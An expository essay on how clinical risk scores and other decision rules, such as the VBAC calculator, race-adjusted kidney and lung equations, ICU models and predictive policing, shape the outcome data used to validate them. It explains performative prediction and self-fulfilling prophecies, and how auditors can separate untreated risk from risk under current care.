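# Auditing, correcting and withdrawing decision rules that have changed their own outcome data

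## Decision rules, outcome data and the terms needed

A decision rule is a formula, score or model whose output helps determine what happens to a person, such as who gets a drug or who has surgery. In medicine, most of these rules are called risk scores or clinical calculators. Developers build them from outcome data, which are records of what happened to earlier patients, and check them against more outcome data. Once clinicians start acting on a rule, though, new outcome data depend partly on the rule's output.

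A pregnant woman who had her first child by caesarean can schedule another caesarean, or go into labour and try for a vaginal birth. Since 2007 American obstetricians have had a calculator that estimates her chance of succeeding. For *Automating Racism* (2024), Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues interviewed clinicians and patients at four US sites in 2019 and 2020. An obstetrician at one site said that patients who scored below 63% had a caesarean, while the clinic could offer labour to those above 63%. If a woman at that clinic scores 40%, she has a caesarean, and her record shows only that. The record would be the same even if she would have had an easy vaginal birth. Nobody can then find out whether 40% was too low for her, and her case can't help the clinic if it later uses its records to check how well the calculator predicts.

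Clinicians sometimes make exceptions. One patient in the study, given the pseudonym Destiny, scored 12% at a site that enforced cutoffs, but her obstetrician supported her anyway and she gave birth vaginally. Her outcome is consistent with the score, since about one such woman in eight should succeed, but strict enforcement of the policy would have prevented this observation.

Some outcomes would be missing even without a calculator. Of the 31 patients in the study, 23 went into labour, 13 of whom gave birth vaginally, and eight had a scheduled caesarean. One woman who scored 77% preferred the operation. These are selective outcomes, meaning that results are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Machine-learning researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. A cutoff makes the selection much worse because it removes people from one end of the scale, where a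 mistake in the rule would do most harm.

How can anyone check, correct or withdraw a decision rule that has helped to produce the evidence used to judge it? Withdrawing a rule means taking it out of use, with or without a replacement.

### Building and validating a calculator

Developers begin with an outcome and a group of people for whom they know it. For the birth calculator the outcome was vaginal birth, and the group was women who had attempted labour. Next come the predictors, facts available when the decision has to be made. Here they included age, body mass index, any earlier vaginal delivery, the reason for the previous caesarean, and race and ethnicity. A regression then finds the weight for each predictor that best fits the records. For a yes-or-no outcome the standard choice is logistic regression:

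$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance, the $x$'s are the predictors and the $b$'s are their coefficients. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$. In the birth calculator, for example, an earlier vaginal delivery had a coefficient of 0.888, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4.

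Validation means testing the finished formula on people whose data were not used to fit it. Developers often start with records they held back from their own data (internal validation), and other groups then try the formula on patients from elsewhere (external validation). External validation is the harder test, and it can show that a predictor does not work. The STONE score, which estimates the chance of a kidney stone in people with flank pain, gives a patient three points out of 13 for not being Black. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) reports an external validation in which this item did not predict kidney stones.

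The regression produces only a probability. The threshold for action, the probability at which clinicians act, is a separate choice that needs its own justification. Clinicians who used a cutoff for the birth calculator relied on a finding that women who attempted labour with scores below 60% had twice the complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. Rubashkin and colleagues respond that the absolute risks are small either way, and that professional guidelines advise against restricting access on the basis of relative risk. At least one group practice also used a cutoff because its members shared patients and wanted to be consistent.

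### Discrimination and calibration

Validation studies mostly report two properties, and a rule can have either without the other.

In a hypothetical group of ten women who all attempt labour, the calculator predicts an 80% chance of vaginal birth for five and a 40% chance for the other five. Four of the first five and two of the second five give birth vaginally, so the observed frequencies are also 80% and 40%. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so the calculator is perfectly calibrated in this group.

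Discrimination is how well the rule ranks people who have the outcome above people who don't. One way to measure it is to pair each of the six women who gave birth vaginally with each of the four who didn't, which makes 24 pairs. The woman who gave birth vaginally had the higher score in 12 pairs and the lower score in two, and the scores tied in the other ten. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.71. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

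If every score is halved, to 40% and 20%, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.71, but the calibration is very poor. If all ten women are instead given a score of 60%, the rule is calibrated, because six of the ten gave birth vaginally, but it can't distinguish one woman from another (AUC 0.5).

Finally, if the 63% cutoff is applied to the original scores, the five women at 40% have caesareans and drop out of the records. This leaves the five women who scored 80%, four of whom gave birth vaginally. Calibration among them still looks perfect, but the AUC falls to 0.5 because they all have the same score. The records would be identical even if the calculator had been badly wrong about the low scorers and four of those five would also have given birth vaginally.

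### Predicting well, doing good and being fair

A good validation study supports only the claim that the rule predicts well in people like those in the study. Readers often take it to support two further claims.

One claim is that using the rule improves outcomes. Testing this requires comparing patients whose clinicians used the rule with similar patients whose clinicians didn't. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because an accurate score may change nothing. Some clinicians in the birth study stopped using the calculator because the number made no difference to patients who already knew what they wanted. One site ran a quality project around its cutoff, but the aim was to find clinicians who might be supporting low-scoring women inappropriately. A project like that measures compliance with the rule, and it also tends to reduce the number of births that could show the rule to be wrong.

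The other claim is that the rule's use is fair. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), whose Care Assessment Need models flag patients at risk of hospitalization or death. The models have good discrimination and calibration across the VA's patients and do not use race as an input. Even so, an early analysis suggested that the model for death within a year systematically missed high-risk Black veterans. Age carries the most weight in that model, and Black veterans die younger on average, so the model may underestimate their risk and overestimate White veterans' risk, errors that partly cancel when the model is checked on the whole population.

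That example also counts against a tempting shortcut, which is to treat a rule as fair because it doesn't ask about race.

### What a race coefficient is

A race coefficient is a term in a formula that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. In the original birth calculator, the coefficient was −0.671 for Black women and −0.680 for Hispanic women. These are changes in log-odds, and each roughly halves the predicted odds of success. If a White woman's predicted chance was 70%, above the 63% cutoff, a Black woman who matched her on every other predictor would get 54%, below the cutoff.

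One patient, Beatriz (also a pseudonym), had a Hispanic mother and a White father and gave birth at a site with cutoffs. Her obstetrician suggested recording her as White, because recording her as Hispanic would lower her score by a few points. Her score was 56% as White and 40% as Hispanic. The published coefficient for the term reproduces this gap, since multiplying the odds at 56% (1.27) by 0.507 gives 0.64, a probability of 39%. Beatriz took the episode as proof that the process was arbitrary, and the input, at least, does seem arbitrary.

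Other formulas adjust for race differently. Two widely used kidney equations multiplied the estimated kidney function of Black patients, one by 1.210 and the other by 1.159. US lung-testing machines applied a correction of 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients.

Such terms got in mostly through ordinary statistics. Vyas and colleagues grant that the developers followed a "defensible empirical logic": they looked for patient characteristics that correlated with the outcome, found that race did, and put it in the model. A coefficient obtained this way records an average difference between groups in the development data, but the regression can't identify what caused it. If obstetricians had been quicker to abandon labour and operate when the patient was Black, the data would show a lower chance of success for Black women. The calculator would then predict a lower chance for the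 next Black patient, as if the difference were due to her and not to how obstetricians had treated earlier patients. Developers also did not include every characteristic that correlated with the outcome. Marital status and type of insurance were correlated with success in the birth data, but neither was included in the formula.

According to a National Academies publication, the physician Samuel Cartwright argued in 1851 that slavery was good for Black people's health, and he used the spirometer, an instrument that measures lung capacity, to support this claim.

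A serious argument for keeping race terms is that if the outcome occurs at different rates in two groups, for whatever reason, dropping the term can make a formula's predictions too high for one group and too low for the other. Defenders of the kidney adjustment warned that removing it might lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment of Black patients. Vyas and colleagues propose asking of any such term whether the evidence for it is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies it, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. Much of the dispute is about what to do when the evidence for a term is robust but using it would worsen inequities.

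### Four calculators

The heart-risk calculator estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to guide the prescription of statins. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, it returned a higher initial risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors. The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) is the one described above. Lung-function equations compare a patient's breathing test with the value expected for someone of the same age, height, sex and, until recently, race. The kidney-function equation uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood.

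All four rules had race terms, but they differ greatly in how much each rule could affect the quantity used to check it.

Kidney function is the simplest case, because a laboratory can measure filtration directly, though with some trouble, and the equation has little influence on the result. Lung function has no such standard, as Vyas and Levy (2026) point out in *From Recommendation to Reality*, so the equation itself helps to define who has abnormal lungs. The birth calculator could determine which outcomes were observed without changing the outcome of any birth. The heart risk rule changes the outcome itself, because a high score leads to a statin, which prevents some of the heart attacks that the score predicted. Here a doctor needs to know the untreated risk, which is the chance of the outcome without the recommended treatment, but the records of treated patients don't show it.

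### The turn against race coefficients since 2020

Critics had already challenged individual formulas, but Vyas and colleagues gathered examples from across medicine in a single article in June 2020, and institutions began to act soon after. That year, the American Medical Association adopted policies recognizing race as a social construct, and a committee of the US House of Representatives asked for information on the misuse of race in clinical care. KFF, a health-policy research organization, reported that several large hospital systems had removed race from their estimates of kidney function by late 2021. The committee's final report, published in October 2021, found that professional societies were asking for more research before acting.

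Replacements followed one at a time. A race-free kidney equation, which does not use race as an input, came out in September 2021, and a new birth calculator without race or ethnicity appeared the same year. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single lung equation for everyone, which its publishers call "race-neutral". The heart risk calculator also has a race-free successor, PREVENT. Vyas and Levy count at least eight algorithms revised this way between 2020 and May 2026.

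Adoption has been uneven. The VA switched its kidney equation quickly, then suspended the change to its lung equations over possible effects on disability benefits and cancer surgery. Vyas and Levy, who both belong to a professional alliance that works on equity in lung testing, attribute the slower uptake of the lung equations largely to the lack of a gold standard.

The public is less opposed to the use of race than the direction of reform might suggest. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,750 US adults and found that 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. About 30% of Black and Hispanic respondents wanted race left out, compared with 17% of White respondents. Because the question combined race with "all available information", the answers are probably weak evidence of what people think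 about any particular coefficient.

In November 2026, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) still described a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) notes that federal regulations have placed duties on health care providers over tools that use race since May 2025. But a 2026 rule from the federal health department ends the use of unequal effects as a test of discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

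Deleting a race term also leaves the old records unchanged. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that simple removal is insufficient because historically biased data still shape the model. This can happen with the new birth calculator, which treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, although Rubashkin and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary first caesareans. The race-free formula therefore still includes an earlier clinical decision, recorded as part of the patient's history.

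## How a rule in use changes the data that judge it

Acting on a risk score can make the predicted outcome more or less likely, depending on whether patients with a bad forecast get less treatment or more. A rule can also distort the records without changing anyone's health, by determining whose outcomes are recorded or by defining the outcome.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which hospital patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. When the model flags a patient, doctors give intravenous fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the record shows a high predicted risk followed by a good outcome, just as it would for a false alarm.

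An invented example shows how this affects a validation study. A model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of low blood pressure and another 100 a 10% risk, and both figures are right for patients who get ordinary care. Under ordinary care, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would have low blood pressure, and the AUC would be 0.70. Doctors now treat the high-risk group early, and only 20 of them have low blood pressure. The model seems to overstate their risk twofold, and the AUC falls to 0.60 because the two groups' outcomes are more alike. Early treatment has prevented low blood pressure in 20 patients, but a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

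This is a self-defeating prediction, one whose use makes the predicted outcome less likely, and often that is why it is used. Some US school districts, for example, predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses this case throughout. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models used with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate. In the invented example, 40% is still the correct untreated risk, but the hospital's new records contain no patients who could confirm it.

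### Withheld treatment that brings the outcome about

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It is expensive and often causes complications, so a hospital might reasonably refuse it to patients who are very unlikely to survive. In a second hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model fitted to records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 the hospital therefore keeps such patients off ECMO, and they die, so the model predicts 0% when analysts refit it to the newer records.

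A small error is enough to start this. If the true figure in 2020 was 11%, the model was wrong by two points, yet the later deaths would make it look slightly too optimistic. ECMO may also improve over the years, but this hospital's data would not show that for transplant patients, because none of them would receive it.

Real data are available from cardiac arrest, where the forecast usually comes from doctors weighing several tests and not from a formula. Many patients who are still in a coma after resuscitation die because doctors expect no recovery and stop or limit life support. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know what full treatment would have achieved. Of these, 867 died after doctors stopped life support because of a poor neurological outlook,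 and the others died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after less intensive care. Small groups drawn from 38 experts reviewed each of these cases. In 63.8% of them, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. All the experts reviewing a case agreed on this in 15.9% of cases, and in 36.2% they all put the chance below 1%.

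The 63.8% figure uses a very low bar and the most optimistic opinion in each group. With the bar at 10%, at least one expert was that hopeful in 14.2% of cases, and all the experts were in only 18 of the 1,431 cases. So most of these patients probably had little chance, but some had a real chance. A study that counts every death as proof of a hopeless condition will therefore make the tests that led to those decisions look better than they are.

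A German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 101 people who were still comatose three days after the arrest and whose doctors did not stop life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Of these, 29 had a reflex test in the first week, and five of the 29 had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes, a standard sign that a patient will do badly. If a hospital had stopped treatment on that sign alone, all five would have died, and its data would have shown no case in which the sign was wrong.

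However, nobody with two or more bad markers within 14 days did well, which suggests that doctors who follow the guidelines and combine several tests are mostly right. The sample is small, and the study had to leave out 39 patients because doctors had stopped their life support early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly. Goetze and colleagues conclude that self-fulfilling prophecy is probably not the main explanation for their findings, though they can't exclude it.

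### Outcomes that nobody observes

Cutoffs for the birth calculator leave gaps in a clinic's records, and the best-known mathematical treatment of such gaps comes from research on policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues wrote *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) when Los Angeles and other US cities were using PredPol software to decide where to send patrols.

In their model a single officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crime in the other neighbourhood adds nothing because nobody was there to see it. The model makes the generous assumption that the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate. It also assumes that patrols have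 no effect on crime, so they can distort only the records.

If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the officer may end up being sent to A nine days in ten, and the imbalance will never correct itself.

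If the rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B, with probability 1. The expected share of new balls that are red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the current numbers of balls and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the crime rates. An unbiased record would give $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$, about 48%, every time. Instead the crime rates are multiplied by the number of visits, and B's small advantage compounds.

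However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and follows the average path, B's share reaches 90% only when the urn holds about 350 billion balls. When the rates are this close, luck in the first few weeks matters far more in practice than the runaway.

The effect is much faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with estimates of drug use in Oakland, in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per round to imitate the software's limited memory. A force deployed in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of its officers to the busier of two neighbourhoods. Over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which reach the records wherever the officers happen to be, weakened the effect but did not remove it. (The remedy in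 the paper is to discard some of the discoveries from heavily patrolled places.)

A strict cutoff in a clinic is harsher than the urn, which at least sends the officer to the neglected neighbourhood now and then.

### A cutoff that defines the outcome

Suppose a lung-testing machine labels patients as impaired if their result is below 80% of the expected value. A researcher later tests how well this percentage identifies impaired patients, using diagnoses from medical records. Those diagnoses came from the machine, so every impaired patient has a lower percentage than every unimpaired one, and the AUC is a perfect 1. If the manufacturer moved the cutoff to 70%, many patients would no longer be labeled impaired, but the AUC would still be 1. Even if the expected value were far too high for some group of people, this study would not reveal it.

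In this example the machine doesn't affect anyone's lungs, and no records are missing. Evidence against the cutoff has to come from something the machine did not label, such as breathlessness or death. Policing has a milder version of the problem. PredPol uses only recorded incidents, so, as Ensign and colleagues note, it predicts where people will report or discover incidents, which may not be where crime happens.

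*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews a classification of feedback loops that partly overlaps with the cases discussed here. An "outcome" loop occurs when a decision changes the event itself. A "model" loop occurs when the data depend on earlier predictions, as when a bank knows the repayment history only of people to whom it lent. None of the six kinds of loop quite fits a cutoff that defines the outcome. One kind does cover people who change their own data, such as a patient who might exaggerate symptoms because she knows that high-risk patients get extra follow-up. Beatriz's obstetrician was doing something similar on her behalf when he suggested recording her as White.

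### Performative prediction

Social scientists discussed predictions that change their own targets long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that such a forecast can still come true. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces $\hat y$, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true when $R(\hat y)=\hat y$, and at least one such $\hat y$ exists if $R$ is continuous.

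A cutoff can make outcomes change abruptly with the forecast, leaving no single forecast that stays correct once people act on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half. If distancing always works, and its absence always leads to many cases, then any forecast above one half, such as 80%, leads to few cases, and any other forecast, such as 20%, leads to many. The solution is to make two forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are correct whatever the officials do. In medicine, the forecast without intervention is the untreated risk.

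When a rule is self-fulfilling, more than one forecast can prove correct. Suppose in the ECMO example better machines have raised survival among treated transplant patients to 12%. A model that predicts 12% puts these patients above the cutoff, so they get ECMO and 12% survive, but a model that predicts 0% keeps them off ECMO and none survive. Both models are perfectly accurate, and a hospital that uses the second has no records from which it could learn the first.

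Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned these ideas into a general framework. A model has parameters $\theta$, such as the coefficients of a risk score. Ordinary statistics assumes that the records come from one fixed distribution. In this framework they come from $D(\theta)$, the distribution of patient characteristics and outcomes that results when people use the model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a record $z$, its average error in use is the performative risk:

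$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Because $\theta$ appears twice, the developer can reduce the error either by fitting the existing records better or by deploying a model that changes people so that they become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first "learning" and the second "steering".

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the records that its own use produces:

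$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if refitting it to current data gives the same model. The ECMO model that predicts 0% is stable.

### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Stability is easy to check because it requires only data collected while the model is in use. Checking optimality requires knowing what the records would look like under every other model. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that, in general, neither property implies the other.

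A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. Each patient has a characteristic $X$, equal to 1 or −1. The model predicts a chance of $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true chance is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so a higher prediction makes the outcome slightly more likely. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable value of $\theta$ is 0.25. The model then predicts 75% for patients with $X=1$, and 75% of them have the outcome. With the optimal value, one third, the model predicts 83% for the same patients, but only 77% have the outcome, so it is badly calibrated. Its mean squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the stronger prediction moves both groups further from 50% and makes their outcomes easier to predict. If the outcome is a heart attack, the high-risk group has almost two more heart attacks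 per 100 people under the "optimal" model than under the stable one.

The word "optimal" is misleading in a medical setting because performative risk measures only how well the model predicts, unless the loss function includes patients' welfare.

A stable model can have the highest performative risk of any available model, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. With one choice of constants, their example has a single parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1, records that all equal $z=0.75\theta$, and a loss of $-\theta z+\tfrac12\theta^2$. For any fixed $z$ between −1 and 1, the best choice is $\theta=z$. Zero is therefore stable, because $\theta=0$ produces records of 0, which it fits best. But substituting $z=0.75\theta$ into the loss gives a performative risk of $-0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta=0$. Starting from $\theta=1$, repeated refitting moves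 $\theta$ to 0.75, then 0.56, and on towards zero, and the performative risk rises at every step.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal parameters are close together if the loss function is well behaved and the records respond only weakly to the model. Applying this theorem requires knowing how strongly the records respond, and data from a single stable model can't show this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, like Miller and colleagues, compare a stable model to an echo chamber.

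The basic framework also assumes that $D(\theta)$ depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same records. This assumption fits medicine poorly, because treatments improve and earlier decisions stay in patients' histories.

### When a rise in AUC means harm

Work on performative prediction is mostly about accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to the patients and whether the usual accuracy measures would detect harm.

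Their setting has a treatment that patients either get or don't get, an outcome $Y$ that either happens or doesn't, and one patient characteristic $X$ with two values. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everybody or nobody. This is the earlier policy, $\pi_0$. The model $f$ then predicts the chance of $Y=1$ from $X$, and doctors treat the patients whose prediction exceeds a threshold $\lambda$:

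$$\pi_f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)\le\lambda\end{cases}$$

Doctors use some rules to reserve treatment for patients likely to have a good outcome, such as surviving a year, and others to direct treatment to patients at high risk of a bad one, such as a heart attack. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is an example of the first kind and is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment.

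The paper's two central definitions are separate from each other. A model with its threshold is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi_f)\ge \mathrm{AUC}(\pi_0)$$

It is *harmful* to the patients with $X=x$ if their outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. When $Y=1$ is desirable, that means

$$p_f(Y=1\mid X=x)<p_0(Y=1\mid X=x)$$

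and when $Y=1$ is undesirable the inequality is reversed.

The paper's motivating case is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the rule withholds radiotherapy from the patients who benefit most from it.

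In an invented example, everyone had radiotherapy under the old policy, and survival was 40% with fast-growing tumours and 70% with slow-growing ones. The rule stops radiotherapy for the fast-growing group, and their survival falls to 25%. Nothing changes for the slow-growing group. With 100 patients in each group, the results are as follows.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 25 |
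| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Share of all survivors who had slow-growing tumours | 70/110 = 64% | 70/95 = 74% |
| Share of all deaths that were in the fast-growing group | 60/90 = 67% | 75/105 = 71% |
| AUC (the average of the two shares) | 0.65 | 0.73 |

With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of those two shares. It has gone up by 0.07, while 15 more patients per 100 in the fast-growing group have died. A monitoring committee that looked only at the AUC would think the rule was working well.

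A rising AUC is not always bad news, though. What it means depends on whether the predicted outcome is desirable and on what doctors did before, as van Amsterdam and colleagues set out in a table with eight cases:

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, the rule was | If the AUC falls, the rule was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable (the rule treats patients with a good outlook) | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
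| Desirable | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable (the rule treats high-risk patients) | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The AUC rises if the outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher score, or less common in the group with the lower score. Everybody had the same treatment before, so the rule changes treatment for only one group, and the earlier policy determines which one. In the radiotherapy example it is the low-scoring group, so a higher AUC must mean that fewer of them survived. The sepsis example belongs in the bottom row if doctors gave nobody early treatment before the model. The AUC fell there because the treatment worked. The paper calls that case "beneficial self-defeating" and warns that a hospital might respond by withdrawing a useful rule.

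The paper also proves that if treatment makes $Y=1$ more likely in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling, however well or badly it ranked patients beforehand. If treatment makes $Y=1$ less likely in both groups, the model is not self-fulfilling. So if everyone was getting a life-saving treatment and a hospital then restricts it to patients with a good outlook, the AUC must rise. A good validation study beforehand does not prevent this, even if it used patients from elsewhere.

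Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of group sizes and treatment effects and found that harmful self-fulfilling rules can arise in ordinary conditions. Such rules appeared with moderate effects, with treatments that help on average, and without large differences between the groups in how well treatment worked. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulation can't be used to estimate how many hospitals have such a rule.

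Anyone who knows that the treatment helps both groups doesn't need the table to tell that introducing it does good and withdrawing it does harm. The AUC adds information only when the effect in the affected group is uncertain. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at rules that hospitals adopted without a proper trial.

### Calibration before and after

The paper's second main result is that a model calibrated on the historical records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every value of $X$, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The proof is that calibration before deployment means $f(x)$ equals the old frequency of the outcome, and calibration afterwards means it equals the new frequency. The two frequencies are therefore equal, so deploying the model has not changed how often the outcome occurs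 at any value of $X$.

In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% and 70%, but the frequencies after deployment are 25% and 70%. A calibration check would catch this problem, which did not show in the AUC. It would also flag the sepsis model, which predicted 40% where the frequency was 20%. In this simple setting, the two cases can be told apart because the radiotherapy group did worse than predicted and the sepsis group did better. In a real hospital, a gap can also come from changes in other treatments or from a model that was never right for the local patients.

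The paper goes further and calls a model that stays calibrated "useless for decision-making". That seems too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome in the model, and a rule can do good or harm that this outcome does not measure. If radiotherapy had done nothing for fast-growing tumours, stopping it would have left survival at 40% and the model perfectly calibrated at both times. The patients would also have avoided the side effects, which is what the hospital wanted.

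### Beyond two groups and one earlier policy

These results rest on strong assumptions: the characteristic $X$ has two values, the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues chose this simple setting deliberately and left more general ones to later work.

The assumption about the earlier policy is probably the least realistic, since doctors usually treat some patients in each group before a rule arrives. Suppose they had been giving radiotherapy to half of each group, and that it raises survival from 25% to 40% with fast-growing tumours and from 60% to 70% with slow-growing ones. The rule now changes treatment for both groups. Out of 100 patients in each, five more with slow-growing tumours survive and seven or eight more with fast-growing tumours die, yet the AUC rises from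 0.66 to 0.73. If survival without radiotherapy in the slow-growing group was 50% instead of 60%, the rule saves ten people there and does more good than harm overall. The AUC still rises, from 0.64 to 0.73, so its rise no longer shows whether the rule has caused a net loss of life or a net gain.

A change in the mix of patients can alter the AUC even if no one's treatment or survival changes. In the original example, if the share of fast-growing tumours falls from a half to a fifth, the AUC drops from 0.65 to 0.60, which would count as a benefit according to the table.

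With more than two kinds of patient, the calibration result weakens too. Two kinds might both have a predicted risk of 30%, and the rule's treatment might lower the risk to 20% for one and raise it to 40% for the other. If the two kinds are equally common, 30% of the people with that score still have the outcome. The model looks calibrated before and after the rule is introduced, although the rule has helped half of these patients and harmed the other half. The same can happen within one group if patients differ in a way the model does not record.

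## Auditing a rule whose advice changed the outcomes

Auditors usually check a rule by comparing its predictions with what happened. Once clinicians act on the rule, a gap between the two can mean that the rule is wrong or that the treatment worked. An auditor can sometimes tell which, but must first decide what the rule was meant to predict.

### Three questions

A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the patient's risk without treatment. A manager deciding how many beds to staff needs to know patients' risk under the treatment they now get. A hospital deciding whether to keep the rule needs to know whether patients do better when clinicians use it than they would if clinicians worked without it.

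| Question | What the auditor compares | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule right about untreated risk? | Predictions with the outcomes that would have followed without treatment | Some untreated patients, and the reasons doctors had for treating the others |
| Is it right about risk under current care? | Predictions with outcomes as they occurred | Recent outcomes for everyone the rule scored |
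| Does using it help? | Outcomes with the rule and without it | Similar patients whose clinicians did not use the rule |

*The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of Covid-19 models, argues that each research question has only one matching analysis, and that any other will overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, if developers ignore treatment, their model predicts the risk under the original hospitals' treatment policies. If they count "death or intensive care" as the outcome, the model also gives high scores to people doctors had already chosen for intensive care.

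### A correct rule that looks wrong

Suppose a rule correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of some event if untreated. Doctors treat 800 of them, which halves their risk. The event happens to 160 of the treated patients and 80 of the 200 untreated ones, a total of 240, or 24%. A routine calibration check compares the predicted 40% with the observed 24%, and the rule looks badly calibrated.

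That is a fair answer to the manager's question, since 40% would be a poor guide to how many beds the hospital needs, but it is the wrong answer to the doctor's. It leaves the third question open, because the answer depends on what doctors would have done without the rule. If they would have treated 500 of these patients, chosen at random, 300 would have had the event, so the rule prevented 60 events. If they would have treated the same 800, the rule prevented none.

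The auditor estimates the untreated risk from the 200 untreated patients. If each of the 1,000 patients had a 20% chance of going untreated, each untreated patient represents five people (1 divided by 0.2). Their 80 events then count as 400 out of 1,000, a risk of 40%.

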